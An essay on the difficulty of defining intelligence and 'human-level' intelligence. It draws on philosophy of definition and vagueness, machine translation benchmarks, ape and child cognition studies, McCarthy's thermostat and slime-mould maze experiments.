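# Intelligence as a spectrum, and the difficulty of defining human-level intelligence

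## What a definition of intelligence is for

Intelligence usually refers to the abilities that let people learn, reason and solve problems, some of which other animals and some machines share. No definition of it is generally accepted. Some proposals limit it to abstract thought, while others are broad enough to include a single cell or a thermostat and treat the difference between these and a person as one of degree. "Human-level intelligence" is even harder to define, because it refers to a point on an unspecified scale. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence, often as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

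Suppose a program translates from English into Czech as well as the average adult who speaks both languages. People could still disagree about whether it has human-level intelligence at anything. One person says it clearly does, at translation. Another says that translation is a skill, and that intelligence is something more general. A third accepts translation but thinks the program should be compared with a working translator instead of the average bilingual adult. These people may agree about every sentence the program has ever produced. Further tests of the program will not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what "human-level" and "intelligence" mean.

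The example is close to real life. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest in which judges rank programs and human translations together. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported that the human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed earlier rounds and found that the human translation came first for five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of three in 2024. The quality of the human translations varied, though. Judges marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of their segments, depending on the languages, and in 2023 the human translation from Chinese into English came twelfth out of 16.

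There is also evidence on the other side. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs across 109 languages that most leading programs translate badly. One of them is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose a feminine Czech word for the nurses, and a human translator did not. Contributors picked these inputs because programs fail on them, so the collection shows where programs are weak, not how well they translate an ordinary page. A program can translate an ordinary page better than many translators do and still mistranslate the sentence about the nurses. Whether such a program has reached human level depends on the definition, and it is not obvious what sort of definition could settle the question.

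### Kinds of definition

The word "defining" covers several different activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the examples of a commission defining the border between two countries, a court defining "person" and a chemist discovering the definition of gold. The commission may want precision, the court fairness and the chemist accuracy, and a definition that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for another.

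A theoretical definition states conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a word to apply. "A bachelor is an unmarried male" is the textbook attempt, and it fails because baby boys and male dogs meet both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* points out that a single imagined counterexample is enough to refute such a definition. A successful one would settle whether the word applies in every case, including that of the translation program.

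A working definition is a rough rule that people adopt for one purpose and allow to have exceptions. For example, a doctor may count a patient as obese if weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres exceeds 30. This rule misclassifies some athletes because it ignores the difference between fat and muscle, but doctors keep it because it is quick and mostly right. *What is Intelligence?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, defends this approach and defines intelligence, roughly, as the power to achieve goals divided by the resources used. Its best argument is the example of self-driving cars. Since the 1930s, people have applied that term to cars that followed a buried cable, and to a car that crossed the United States in 1995 and drove itself for 98.2 percent of the way. The cars improved even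 though nobody had a precise definition of the term. But engineers didn't need one to judge whether one car was better than another, because they had precise measures of other things, such as accident rates and the share of a trip completed without human help.

A stipulative definition simply assigns a meaning to a term. If a philosopher defines a "raimex" as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, then raimexes are rational by definition. A company could likewise define "human-level" as scoring 90 points on a test it designed. That definition could not be false, but readers would not learn from it how the company's program compares with people.

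Philosophers call a definition ostensive when it explains a word by pointing at an example. If someone points at a red block and says "that is red", the listener has to guess whether the word refers to the colour, the shape or the hardness. The listener has much more to guess when someone points at a person and says "that is intelligence".

Most serious proposals about intelligence mix these methods. They try to respect the central uses of the word and then stipulate how it applies in other cases, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. The fair test of an explication is whether the meaning it gives the word suits its purpose, so nobody can judge one without knowing that purpose.

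### Vague words and the heap

Even a good definition may leave some cases open. A man 1.8 metres tall is a borderline case because he is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no further measurement will help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases like his from those that are borderline only for a particular method. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese may be able to settle the question by calculation. Disputes about the abilities of programs contain both kinds. More testing can show how often a program mistranslates a gendered noun, but not how many such mistakes it can make and still count as "human-level".

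Borderline cases give rise to the sorites, a puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain cannot turn something that is not a heap into one. So two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, and repeating the step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. The argument also runs backwards, from a million grains down to the conclusion that one grain is a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle needs only an ordered series with very small steps and a word that is true at one end and false at the other. The same argument could be made with a series of programs, each very slightly better at translation than the one before.

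Most philosophers think the argument is faulty, partly because people use "heap" and "bald" every day without ending up in absurdity, but they disagree about where it goes wrong. Some hold that there is a sharp boundary nobody can find, so one particular grain turns a non-heap into a heap. Others, the supervaluationists, count a statement as true if it is true wherever one might reasonably draw the line. By that rule, a million grains are a heap, one grain is not, and for some numbers in between there is no answer. Both groups accept the clear cases. Nobody can say at which second twilight begins, but noon is still lighter than midnight, so the lack of a sharp line doesn't mean there is no difference.

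Some places to draw the line are still better than others. A statute can fix adulthood at 18 for a special purpose, and people judge such rules by how simple and fruitful they are and by how much ordinary usage they preserve. A line through the borderline cases changes ordinary usage less than one through the clear cases. Naming the comparison group reduces vagueness but does not eliminate it. "Tall for an eighteenth-century French man" is clearer than "tall", but some eighteenth-century Frenchmen were still borderline tall.

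Other words resist definition because no single feature runs through everything they cover. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was games. Some have winners, some need skill, some need company, and it is hard to name a feature that all games share and nothing else has. A cluster concept is one whose members share many of a set of features, none of which is required. Helliwell's *AI and the Cluster Account of Art* describes the philosopher Berys Gaut's version for art, in which an object with all the listed features qualifies, and an object with only some of them can qualify too. If a list had five features and any three were enough, one member could have the first three and another the last three, with only one feature in common. If intelligence is a concept of this sort, it is a mistake to search for its one essential feature, and a program may be a borderline case because it has some of the features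 and lacks others, rather than because it falls partway along a scale.

### Scores and the people behind them

Comparing a program with people seems to avoid these problems, since a score is at least a number. Suppose a program and ten adults who speak English and Czech translate the same letter, and a judge marks each translation out of 100. The adults get 31, 38, 44, 52, 56, 60, 65, 71, 78 and 85. Their median mark is 58, midway between the fifth and sixth marks, with half the adults above it and half below. The program gets 68, which is higher than seven of the ten adults' marks. This puts it at the 70th percentile, meaning that 70% of the group scored lower.

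Ten professional translators then take the same test and get 66, 74, 79, 82, 85, 87, 90, 92, 94 and 97. Their median is 86. The program beats one of them and drops to the 10th percentile. Ten adults from a country where hardly anyone speaks Czech would mostly leave the page blank, so their median would be zero, and a program that got one line right would beat it. The comparison group is the people whose performance sets the standard, and in this example the program's standing depends on which group we choose. "Human level" means performance that matches a stated human standard, so the phrase is incomplete without a named group and set of tasks.

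Proposals differ on which people an AI system should be compared with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts AGI at roughly the median individual performance of people today. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, uses different comparison groups at different levels. At the lowest level, a system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. The next three levels use skilled adults: a "competent" system reaches their 50th percentile, an "expert" one their 90th and an "exceptional" one their 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

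A definition or test also needs discriminating power, which is how well it separates the cases that someone needs to tell apart. A weighbridge that reads in steps of 20 kilograms works well for lorries, but it shows zero for any letter, so it cannot show which of two letters needs more postage. Similarly, Zouhar and colleagues observe that programs now score so close to the maximum on the usual fixed translation tests that the tests cannot distinguish one strong program from another. In 2025 the organisers of WMT responded by choosing harder documents for several kinds of text. The older tests still separate weak programs from strong ones, but people now need to compare strong programs with each other.

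### Seventy-one definitions

Existing definitions of intelligence differ widely in what they can be used to distinguish. Legg and Hutter (2007) collected 71 of them from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. The psychologist Lewis Terman described intelligence as the ability "to carry on abstract thinking". Edwin Boring, another psychologist, wrote in 1923 that it is whatever intelligence tests measure. Fifty-two experts signed a statement describing it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. The AI researcher David Fogel counts any system as intelligent if it produces adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments.

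These definitions treat the translation program differently. Under Terman's definition, the result depends on whether translation involves abstract thinking, which is about as hard to decide as the original question. Under Boring's, it depends on which test the program takes, and the common tests were made for people. The 52 signatories' definition requires a broader range of abilities, so a program that only translates would probably fail, however well it translated. Fogel's definition might well count the program as intelligent, but it would count a much worse translator for the same reason. Because it doesn't mention people, it also gives no way to tell which of the two has reached human level.

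Legg and Hutter were more hopeful and thought that many of the definitions, suitably interpreted, mean the same thing. They condensed the common features into one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and turned it into a formal measure. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, concluded nearly the opposite, that the existing definitions are not all about the same thing. He arranged them in three nested levels. The lowest is choosing good actions here and now, the next adds learning over a lifetime, and the widest adds language, self-awareness, collaboration and many other human abilities. The example of the translation program gives Rosenbloom some support, because definitions that meant the same thing should not disagree so readily about one simple case.

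Legg and Hutter preferred their definition because it was concise, precise and general, but they did not claim it was the only correct one. Generality is a merit in a theory meant to cover every possible agent. The engineer James Albus had already called for it in 1991, when he wrote that a useful definition should range from an insect to an Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer. But someone choosing between a program and a bilingual neighbour for a translation doesn't need a scale that includes thermostats.

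That suggests that very wide definitions, which apply to almost anything that pursues goals or adapts, do little to distinguish between cases near the human median. This claim needs testing, because a wide definition that yields a number might in principle separate two adults as finely as one likes. A related historical argument is that nobody drew a line at human level because nobody needed one while nothing else came close to rivalling people. What philosophers say about vague words makes this plausible, since people tend to leave criteria undeveloped when no decision depends on them. But people have long drawn lines among themselves. In 1905, for example, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published methods for diagnosing the intellectual level of children.

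The last claim is that the word "life" poses the same problem. Biologists study organisms without an agreed definition of life, and they too have borderline cases, such as viruses. If the comparison holds, past attempts to define life should show what to expect from attempts to define intelligence. The comparison is awkward, however, because most researchers regard the difference between living and non-living things as one of kind, whereas the broadest definitions of intelligence treat all differences in intelligence as differences of degree.

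## Humans as the only example of human-level ability

The historical argument is that nobody drew a line at human level because nobody needed one. On this view, a word gets a sharp boundary only where some decision depends on it. For most of history, nothing non-human came near people in language, mathematics or open-ended planning, so nobody had to decide how near was near enough. Anyone who wanted an example of full intelligence could point at a person, and "what people can do" served as the definition. Human abilities also tended to occur together. Someone who could translate a letter could nearly always plan a journey and follow a joke, so one ability was good evidence of the others and nobody had to say which of them counted.

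Suppose every adult human scores between 40 and 100 on some scale of intelligence, and the cleverest animal scores 5. Three people who set the threshold for human level at 10, 20 and 35 will agree about every living creature, so they may never find out that their definitions differ. The choice of definition first matters when someone builds a machine that scores 25, which passes the two lower thresholds and fails the highest.

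Toolmaking was once a popular way to tell humans from other animals, but in 1960 Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees using tools to fish for termites. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) quotes the palaeontologist Louis Leakey's response: "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans".

People have also drawn lines between humans and animals when nothing rivalled human intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes the tree of Porphyry, a diagram that European teachers of logic used from the third century to the nineteenth, which set humans apart as the rational animals. In 1690, John Locke was confident that animals could not form general ideas. These lines do little to weaken the historical argument, because nothing was known to fall between animals and humans, so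 people could separate the two without saying how much reasoning was enough.

### Apes and young children

Experiments can test how empty that part of the scale really was. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the orangutans six. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it or using a stick to reach a reward. The other six were social, such as copying a solution that someone had just demonstrated or following a person's gaze. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

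The study was designed to separate two hypotheses. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should lead by about the same margin everywhere. If people have instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, young children should lead on the social tasks and be roughly level with apes on the physical ones. Herrmann and colleagues reported these percentages of correct responses:

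| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68 percent correct on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children got 74 percent and the chimpanzees 36. This fits the hypothesis of special social skills much better than the one about general intelligence. Results on individual physical tasks still differed widely. Chimpanzees succeeded with the stick 74 percent of the time and children only 23 percent, whereas children were better at working out from a noise where a reward was hidden, by 85 percent to 61. The researchers noticed that the children led on the causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool. They allowed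 that humans might be specially good at understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example.

Participants could get a third or a half of the answers right by guessing on many tasks. Most of these were physical tasks, so a real difference is harder to see in the physical percentages. Humans also designed and ran the tests, although the researchers found no sign in earlier work that this made much difference to the social results.

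The children's age matters to the historical argument because the researchers chose two-and-a-half-year-olds to test people before schooling had much effect. Read and colleagues describe a later study by Wobber and colleagues that compared children and apes aged two to four. On physical tasks the two groups performed equally well at two, but after that only the children improved. So chimpanzees can match a toddler at dealing with space and quantity without coming close to an adult. The test battery also distinguishes poorly between some very different animals. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of the apes. It would also distinguish poorly between adult humans, since most would presumably get nearly everything right.

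Animals also don't rank in a single order below humans. Herrmann and colleagues point out that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. In *Fighting human hubris*, Hoffmann (2023) objects to using humans as the standard at all, and his main example is the octopus. Its last common ancestor with humans lived about 600 million years ago, and most of its neurons are in its arms. Octopuses learn rather slowly in the laboratory, but some have worked out within minutes that they can put out a bright light by squirting water at it. They can also control eight boneless arms, and "human level" has no meaning for an ability that no human has.

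### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

In one well-known case, an animal seemed to outperform adult humans. In a task that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007, five numerals, drawn at random from 1 to 9, appear on a touch screen for a fraction of a second before white squares cover them. The player then has to touch the squares in the ascending order of the hidden numerals. At the shortest exposure, 210 milliseconds, which is barely long enough for a human eye to move once, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79 percent of the trials right. The nine human participants got between 20 and 40 percent right, according to Roberts and Quillinan in *The Chimp Challenge*.

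The humans had much less practice, though. Roberts and Quillinan note that the published results came from 500 trials for the chimpanzees and 50 for the people, and Ayumu had already done many training sessions. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people on the task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Read and colleagues review an experiment by Cook and Wilson in which trained people reached 90 percent.

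That settles the case of five numerals, but not of longer lists. Ayumu reportedly got 80 percent right with eight. Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the game online that about 170 people played. It was somewhat easier than the original because the numerals always ran consecutively from 1. Sixty-six players came within five percent of Ayumu's score on five numerals, but with nine numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, people succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts. In *Primate Memory*, Matsuzawa maintains that nobody has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals, however much they practise, even when the numerals stay visible until the first touch.

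Researchers also dispute what the task measures. Read and colleagues think Ayumu relies on something like a brief photographic image rather than working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind while using them. They estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory and adult humans about seven. Part of their evidence comes from Bossou in Guinea, where a quarter of the chimpanzees never learn to crack nuts. These chimpanzees can put a nut on a stone anvil and hit it with a fist, or hit a nut on the ground with a stone, but they do not combine anvil, nut and hammer. The estimate rests on several indirect inferences of this kind, so the exact figures are uncertain.

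Even on the most favourable reading of the evidence, the chimpanzee Ayumu is better than nearly all humans at only one narrow task. Nobody has proposed calling him human-level on that basis, because people already know a good deal about what else chimpanzees can and can't do.

### Degree or kind

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the difference between human and animal minds is "one of degree and not of kind", but he still thought the gap was wide. In a passage from the same book that Penn (2011) quotes in *why are we so odd*, he called the difference between the human mind and that of the most advanced ape "enormous", and added that it would remain "immense" even if people had civilised apes as thoroughly as they have dogs. He claimed that small steps could connect the two, however far apart they were.

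Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that animals and people perceive relations between things in similar ways, but they think only people can reason about relations between relations, as when a child sees that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

One experiment illustrates the argument. Two baboons and two people looked at an array of 16 icons, either all alike or all different, and had to choose another array whose icons were related in the same way. Both species learned to do it, which seems to show that they grasped sameness. The experimenters then cut the number of icons in the sample from 16 to two. This hardly affected the people's performance. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

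Penn and colleagues think the baboons were estimating how much variety was on the screen. One measure of variety is entropy, which for *n* different icons is log₂ *n*. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and any number of identical icons have 0. With two icons, "different" is only 1 bit away from "same" instead of 4, so an animal that judges by variety will find it harder to tell them apart, while an animal with a concept of sameness should not.

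Other researchers were not convinced. In a reply printed with the article by Penn and colleagues, Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming described rhesus monkeys that kept judging pairs correctly after the number of items fell from six to two, with no drop in performance on "different" trials. The same monkeys failed to match one pair to another over thousands of attempts, which is odd if the task requires only an estimate of variety. Chimpanzees with some training in symbols passed the matching task. Thompson and Flemming concluded that the important divide is between apes and monkeys. Edward Wasserman replied that newborn babies show no sign of reasoning about relations either. Nobody yet knows which experiences the ability depends on, so the failures of pigeons raised in the ordinary way are weaker evidence than they seem.

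The distinction between degree and kind is not entirely clear-cut, even for those who rely on it. Penn and colleagues describe their discontinuity as one in the *degree* to which different minds approximate an ideal system for manipulating symbols. Their disagreement with Darwin hardly affects the historical argument, because both sides think that adult humans are far ahead of other animals, and the width of that gap, whatever its cause, made a precise line unnecessary.

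### Extinct humans, organisations and machines

The gap between humans and other animals may also be partly an accident of extinction. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, argues that human and animal minds appear discontinuous because all our closest relatives have died out. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that *Homo erectus*, one to two million years ago, still lacked the special social skills that they found in German toddlers, since its brain grew in a more ape-like pattern and its groups left few signs of distinct cultures. Read and colleagues see working memory and stone tools developing together along the line that led to modern humans. If every population on that line were still alive, they would form a gradual series, and schools, courts and employers would have had to decide long ago where to draw lines within it. Extinct humans are the most plausible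 past rivals to modern humans in breadth of ability, but nobody can test them, and the people who met them left no account of how they compared.

Organisations can do things that no individual could, such as designing an airliner, and a large one has a wider range of abilities than any person. But they are made of people, so their abilities have never seemed to belong to a competitor. Organisations do make it harder to define "what people can do". Pothos and Widdows stress that even simple parts of everyday life depend on a "community of knowledge", most of whose members we know nothing about. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy have argued that a child who somehow survived alone on a desert island would grow up with cognitive skills not very different from an ape's. MacLean (2016) therefore separates the question of how culture has raised the abilities of humans as a group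 from that of how humans became so cultural. If Tomasello and Rakoczy are right, much of what we call human ability comes from other people, and comparing an isolated animal with an educated adult partly compares the animal with the adult's society.

Machines overtook people in single abilities quite early. During the Second World War, "computer" was still a job title for people who were good at arithmetic. Pothos and Widdows observe that once electronic computers existed, comparing them with people at arithmetic was as pointless as racing a car against a runner. A precise threshold for human-level ability is useless when the gap is this large, whether the machine or the person is ahead. People expected skilled work with words to be different. In the 1960s, however, researchers found to their dismay that automatic indexes, built only from the words in each document, worked better than indexes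 by expert librarians. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second.

Chimpanzees, calculators and chess programs have equalled or beaten us at particular tasks. But among things alive or running today, other than groups of people, none came close to us across a wide range of abilities. The historical argument depends only on this claim, which the evidence supports well, and not on the stronger claim that people had no rivals at all.

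### The 1921 symposium

The other half of the argument, that people make words precise when they need to, is weaker. Psychologists had strong practical reasons to define intelligence long before any machine could compete with people. During the First World War, the United States Army used intelligence tests to screen recruits, and schools were using them to sort children. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers what they thought intelligence was. Hoffmann calls this survey one of the most famous studies of experts' ideas about intelligence.

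Terman's answer was the one about abstract thinking. Walter Dearborn thought intelligence was the capacity to learn or to profit from experience, and Herbert Woodrow thought it was the capacity to acquire capacity. Legg and Hutter included all three in their collection of definitions. The definitions overlap, but a person who learned practical skills quickly and had no gift for abstraction would do well by Dearborn's and badly by Terman's.

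Edward Thorndike, another contributor, gave the most useful account of the disagreement. He thought that if people sorted human behaviour into what mainly involves intellect and what mainly involves character, skill, taste or temperament, they would agree in perhaps 90 percent of cases, but that they might agree very rarely if they tried to make the division absolute. He doubted that separating intelligence sharply from a person's interests, carefulness or knowledge was worth much time. His 90 percent figure was a guess, but it fits what one would expect of a vague word with many clear cases.

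The contributors knew that test scores offered a tempting way to avoid the difficulty of defining intelligence. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Terman (1921), who had produced one of the best-known scales himself, warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests on a given scale. Two years later, Boring adopted more or less that definition.

No machine rivalled these psychologists, and they still disagreed, so the lack of competitors cannot be the whole reason intelligence has no agreed definition. A defender of the historical argument could fairly answer that they were comparing people with each other, while the line at issue here is between people and everything else, but that doesn't explain the disagreement. The psychologists had to make decisions about recruits and schoolchildren, and they ended up with pass marks. An army can reject everyone below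 a certain score without knowing what the score measures. Practical need seems to produce working definitions much more readily than theoretical ones.

The disagreement more likely exists because "intelligence" covers several abilities that people value differently. If so, a serious competitor to humans would make the question more urgent but no easier. Recent experience is consistent with this. Some writers argued in 2026 that humans are no longer alone in having general intelligence, and there is still no agreed definition.

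### When abilities come apart

For most everyday purposes, people did not need a definition of intelligence because human abilities tend to occur together. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring observed that when a group of people takes two different tests, the differences between individuals are approximately the same on both. Adults' scores stay fairly stable, and children tend to keep their rank within a group as they improve.

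A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. When two abilities are correlated, testing a person on one helps us estimate the other. Suppose translation and arithmetic scores had a correlation of 0.6 among adults, and both followed a bell curve. An adult who translates better than 90 percent of people is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. The best estimate of that person's arithmetic score is 0.6 × 1.28, or about 0.77 standard deviations above the average, which is better than roughly 78 percent of people.

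The inference relies on a correlation measured among people, so it doesn't carry over to a machine that developed in a completely different way. A program that translates better than 90 percent of adults might be hopeless at arithmetic or better at it than anyone alive, and the correlation of 0.6 can't be used to predict which.

Even among humans, abilities that usually occur together sometimes do not. Roberts and Quillinan mention Stephen Wiltshire, who can draw extremely detailed cityscapes from memory and whose language developed late. Pothos and Widdows cite recent brain-imaging research that separates abstract reasoning from language, though philosophers claimed for centuries that such reasoning is impossible without language. Researchers also disagree about whether human abilities have a single source. Penn and colleagues trace most distinctively human abilities to reasoning about relations,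 while a published reply to their article argues for many separate learning mechanisms, for language, physical objects, other minds and so on. If there are many mechanisms, it is easier to see how a machine could have some of the resulting abilities without the others.

Pothos and Widdows ask why we might call a person intelligent for being exceptionally good at arithmetic but don't call a calculator intelligent, although it is better at arithmetic. They answer that intelligence requires generality, meaning the ability to adapt and to transfer what has been learned to other tasks. They likewise think people were reluctant to call Deep Blue intelligent because it could do only one thing, though many blamed its brute-force method.

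Their answer seems right as far as it goes, and bundling explains why the two cases feel so different. People watching the human arithmetician see only sums, but they know what people who can do such sums are usually like, so they infer other abilities. Making the same inference about a calculator would be a mistake, even though it is far above human level at arithmetic. Calling a person "intelligent" on the strength of one skill was always partly a prediction about their other skills.

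Pothos and Widdows propose four elements of intelligence besides language: invention, complex inference, self-awareness and embodiment, which means having a body and knowing about it. They think many other mammals have all four to some degree. In their view, chatbots have language and inference but no body and, as far as anyone can tell, no self-awareness. The list is a reasonable attempt to name the traits that occur together in humans, but it fits poorly with their claims that it should not matter how a system produces intelligent behaviour and that a general notion of intelligence should not depend on a particular kind of body. They could reply that any body would do, since its purpose is to give an agent needs, and therefore curiosity. But a bodiless program that produced first-rate science would still cast some doubt on whether intelligence requires a body.

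Pothos and Widdows explicitly base their idea of intelligence on the greatest human achievements, such as scientific theories and symphonies, rather than on the abilities of the average person. That standard may suit a question about the limits of human thought, but it is wrong for judging whether a program does a particular job as well as an ordinary adult, because most adults have never achieved anything comparable. Requiring generality also leaves open how much of it is enough. Pothos and Widdows would hesitate to call a chatbot intelligent if it were good only at language, but they do not say how many other abilities it would need.

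Machines can fail at tasks that no one would think to test in a person. In March 2025 Pothos and Widdows asked ChatGPT to draw a chessboard at the start of a game. It produced a stylish picture with skilful shading, but got the squares and pieces wrong. A human illustrator with that much skill could be relied on to draw eight squares to a side. ChatGPT did better after an upgrade a few weeks later.

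When a bilingual neighbour translates a letter well from English into Czech, we can usually assume that she would also notice a missing page and ask about an ambiguous sentence instead of guessing. We do not list these abilities when asking her for help, because we take them for granted. A program that translates equally well may lack them, so somebody has to think of each one and test for it.

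## Intelligence as a matter of degree, from thermostats to people

People may be a poor model for intelligence in general, because human abilities usually occur together, while a machine can have some without others. Very broad definitions avoid using people as the model by treating intelligence as a matter of degree, with no natural starting point. The arguments for this view draw on evolution, child development and simple systems that solve problems.

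Animals are usually about as intelligent as their parents. If we could line up a person's ancestors back to single cells, we would find no generation that was clearly the first intelligent one. Individual development is gradual too. Everyone began as a single cell, and nobody can name the day a child became intelligent. The biologist Michael Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, makes both points and adds that engineers can now build intermediate cases that evolution never produced, such as a plate of neurons that learned to fly a flight simulator.

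Intelligence could have developed without a sharp beginning even if single cells have none, so these arguments prove less than they seem to. Similarly, children learn to read gradually, and their parents can't say exactly when it happened, but a newborn can't read at all.

It is not obvious that intelligence increases as a child grows up. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations, while the adult knows more and avoids mistakes the child would make. They think the answer depends on how much time we allow. A person may solve a hard problem immediately because they have met it before, or eventually by trying everything. Legg and Hutter therefore associate intelligence with learning as quickly as the problem permits, and by that standard a child might do very well.

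### A thermostat with three beliefs

The standard example of a very simple system with something like a mind is a thermostat. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", considers one in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). It turns the heating on when a room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy thought such a thermostat could have exactly three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about the weather, whether the heating is on, or its own beliefs.

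McCarthy held that it is legitimate to say a machine believes something if this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. But he saw a modest benefit even here, because the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, however they measure temperature.

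The benefit is easier to see in a larger system. McCarthy's house had separate thermostats upstairs and downstairs, and a third on the furnace for the water temperature. When it got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. Ascribing beliefs to the thermostats gave McCarthy a short list of possible faults without requiring him to know how each part worked.

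He also set limits on ascribing beliefs to machines. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly with what the machine detects, and lead to actions that serve its goals. He would ascribe only as many beliefs as are needed to explain what something does, so a stone, which does nothing, has none. Complexity alone does not justify ascribing beliefs, since a car is more complicated than a thermostat but it is hard to say what a car believes.

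McCarthy was writing about beliefs and did not say that thermostats are intelligent. He preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time rather than combine them into a single concept of mind. He wanted his heating system to have particular new abilities, such as knowing whether an attempt to close a valve had succeeded and reporting any failure. A series of machines with more and more such abilities would run from simple to sophisticated, but it need not form a smooth scale. Other writers, including Albus, put the thermostat at the bottom of a scale of intelligence.

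### A slime mould in a maze

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends part of its life as one very large cell, a network of tubes that crawls in search of food. Nakagaki and colleagues (2000) showed in *Nature* that it can find the shortest path between two points in a maze. They began with the mould spread throughout the maze and put food at two points. Their follow-up paper, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), describes how the parts of the cell in dead ends shrank and a single tube eventually connected the two pieces of food by the shortest route.

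Ants can do something similar. *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* compares the mould with a colony of Argentine ants in the same maze, which was based on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Both found the shortest path. The mould took 12 hours, during which its tubes along the longer routes died out. The ants also found the next-best path after experimenters blocked the shortest one.

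But "solving a maze" means different things for a mould and a rat. The mould was in every corridor from the start, so it only had to abandon the bad routes, whereas a rat has to explore. The 2001 paper suggests that interactions between rhythms inside the cell may be enough to explain the result. A review of research on the mould, *Thoughts from the forest floor*, still counts its behaviour as navigation, because it first builds an exploratory network and then improves the path, much as some autonomous machines plan routes. But the review points out that experimenters usually put animals in mazes to study learning, and that nobody had tested a slime mould twice in the same maze. The experiment shows that a cell without a brain can find a good solution to one kind of problem, but it is weak evidence about what else the cell can do.

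Specialists on slime moulds were not especially surprised. NPR's *slime mould smarts* (2000) reported that they thought the result far from remarkable.

### Levin's continuum of cognition

Levin has developed the most ambitious recent version of the continuum. He defines intelligence as how competently something moves through a space towards the regions it prefers, without getting stuck somewhere that is merely better than its immediate surroundings. The space can be an ordinary room, the set of shapes a body could take, or the set of possible patterns of gene activity. By this definition, a group of cells that rebuilds a missing limb is solving a problem.

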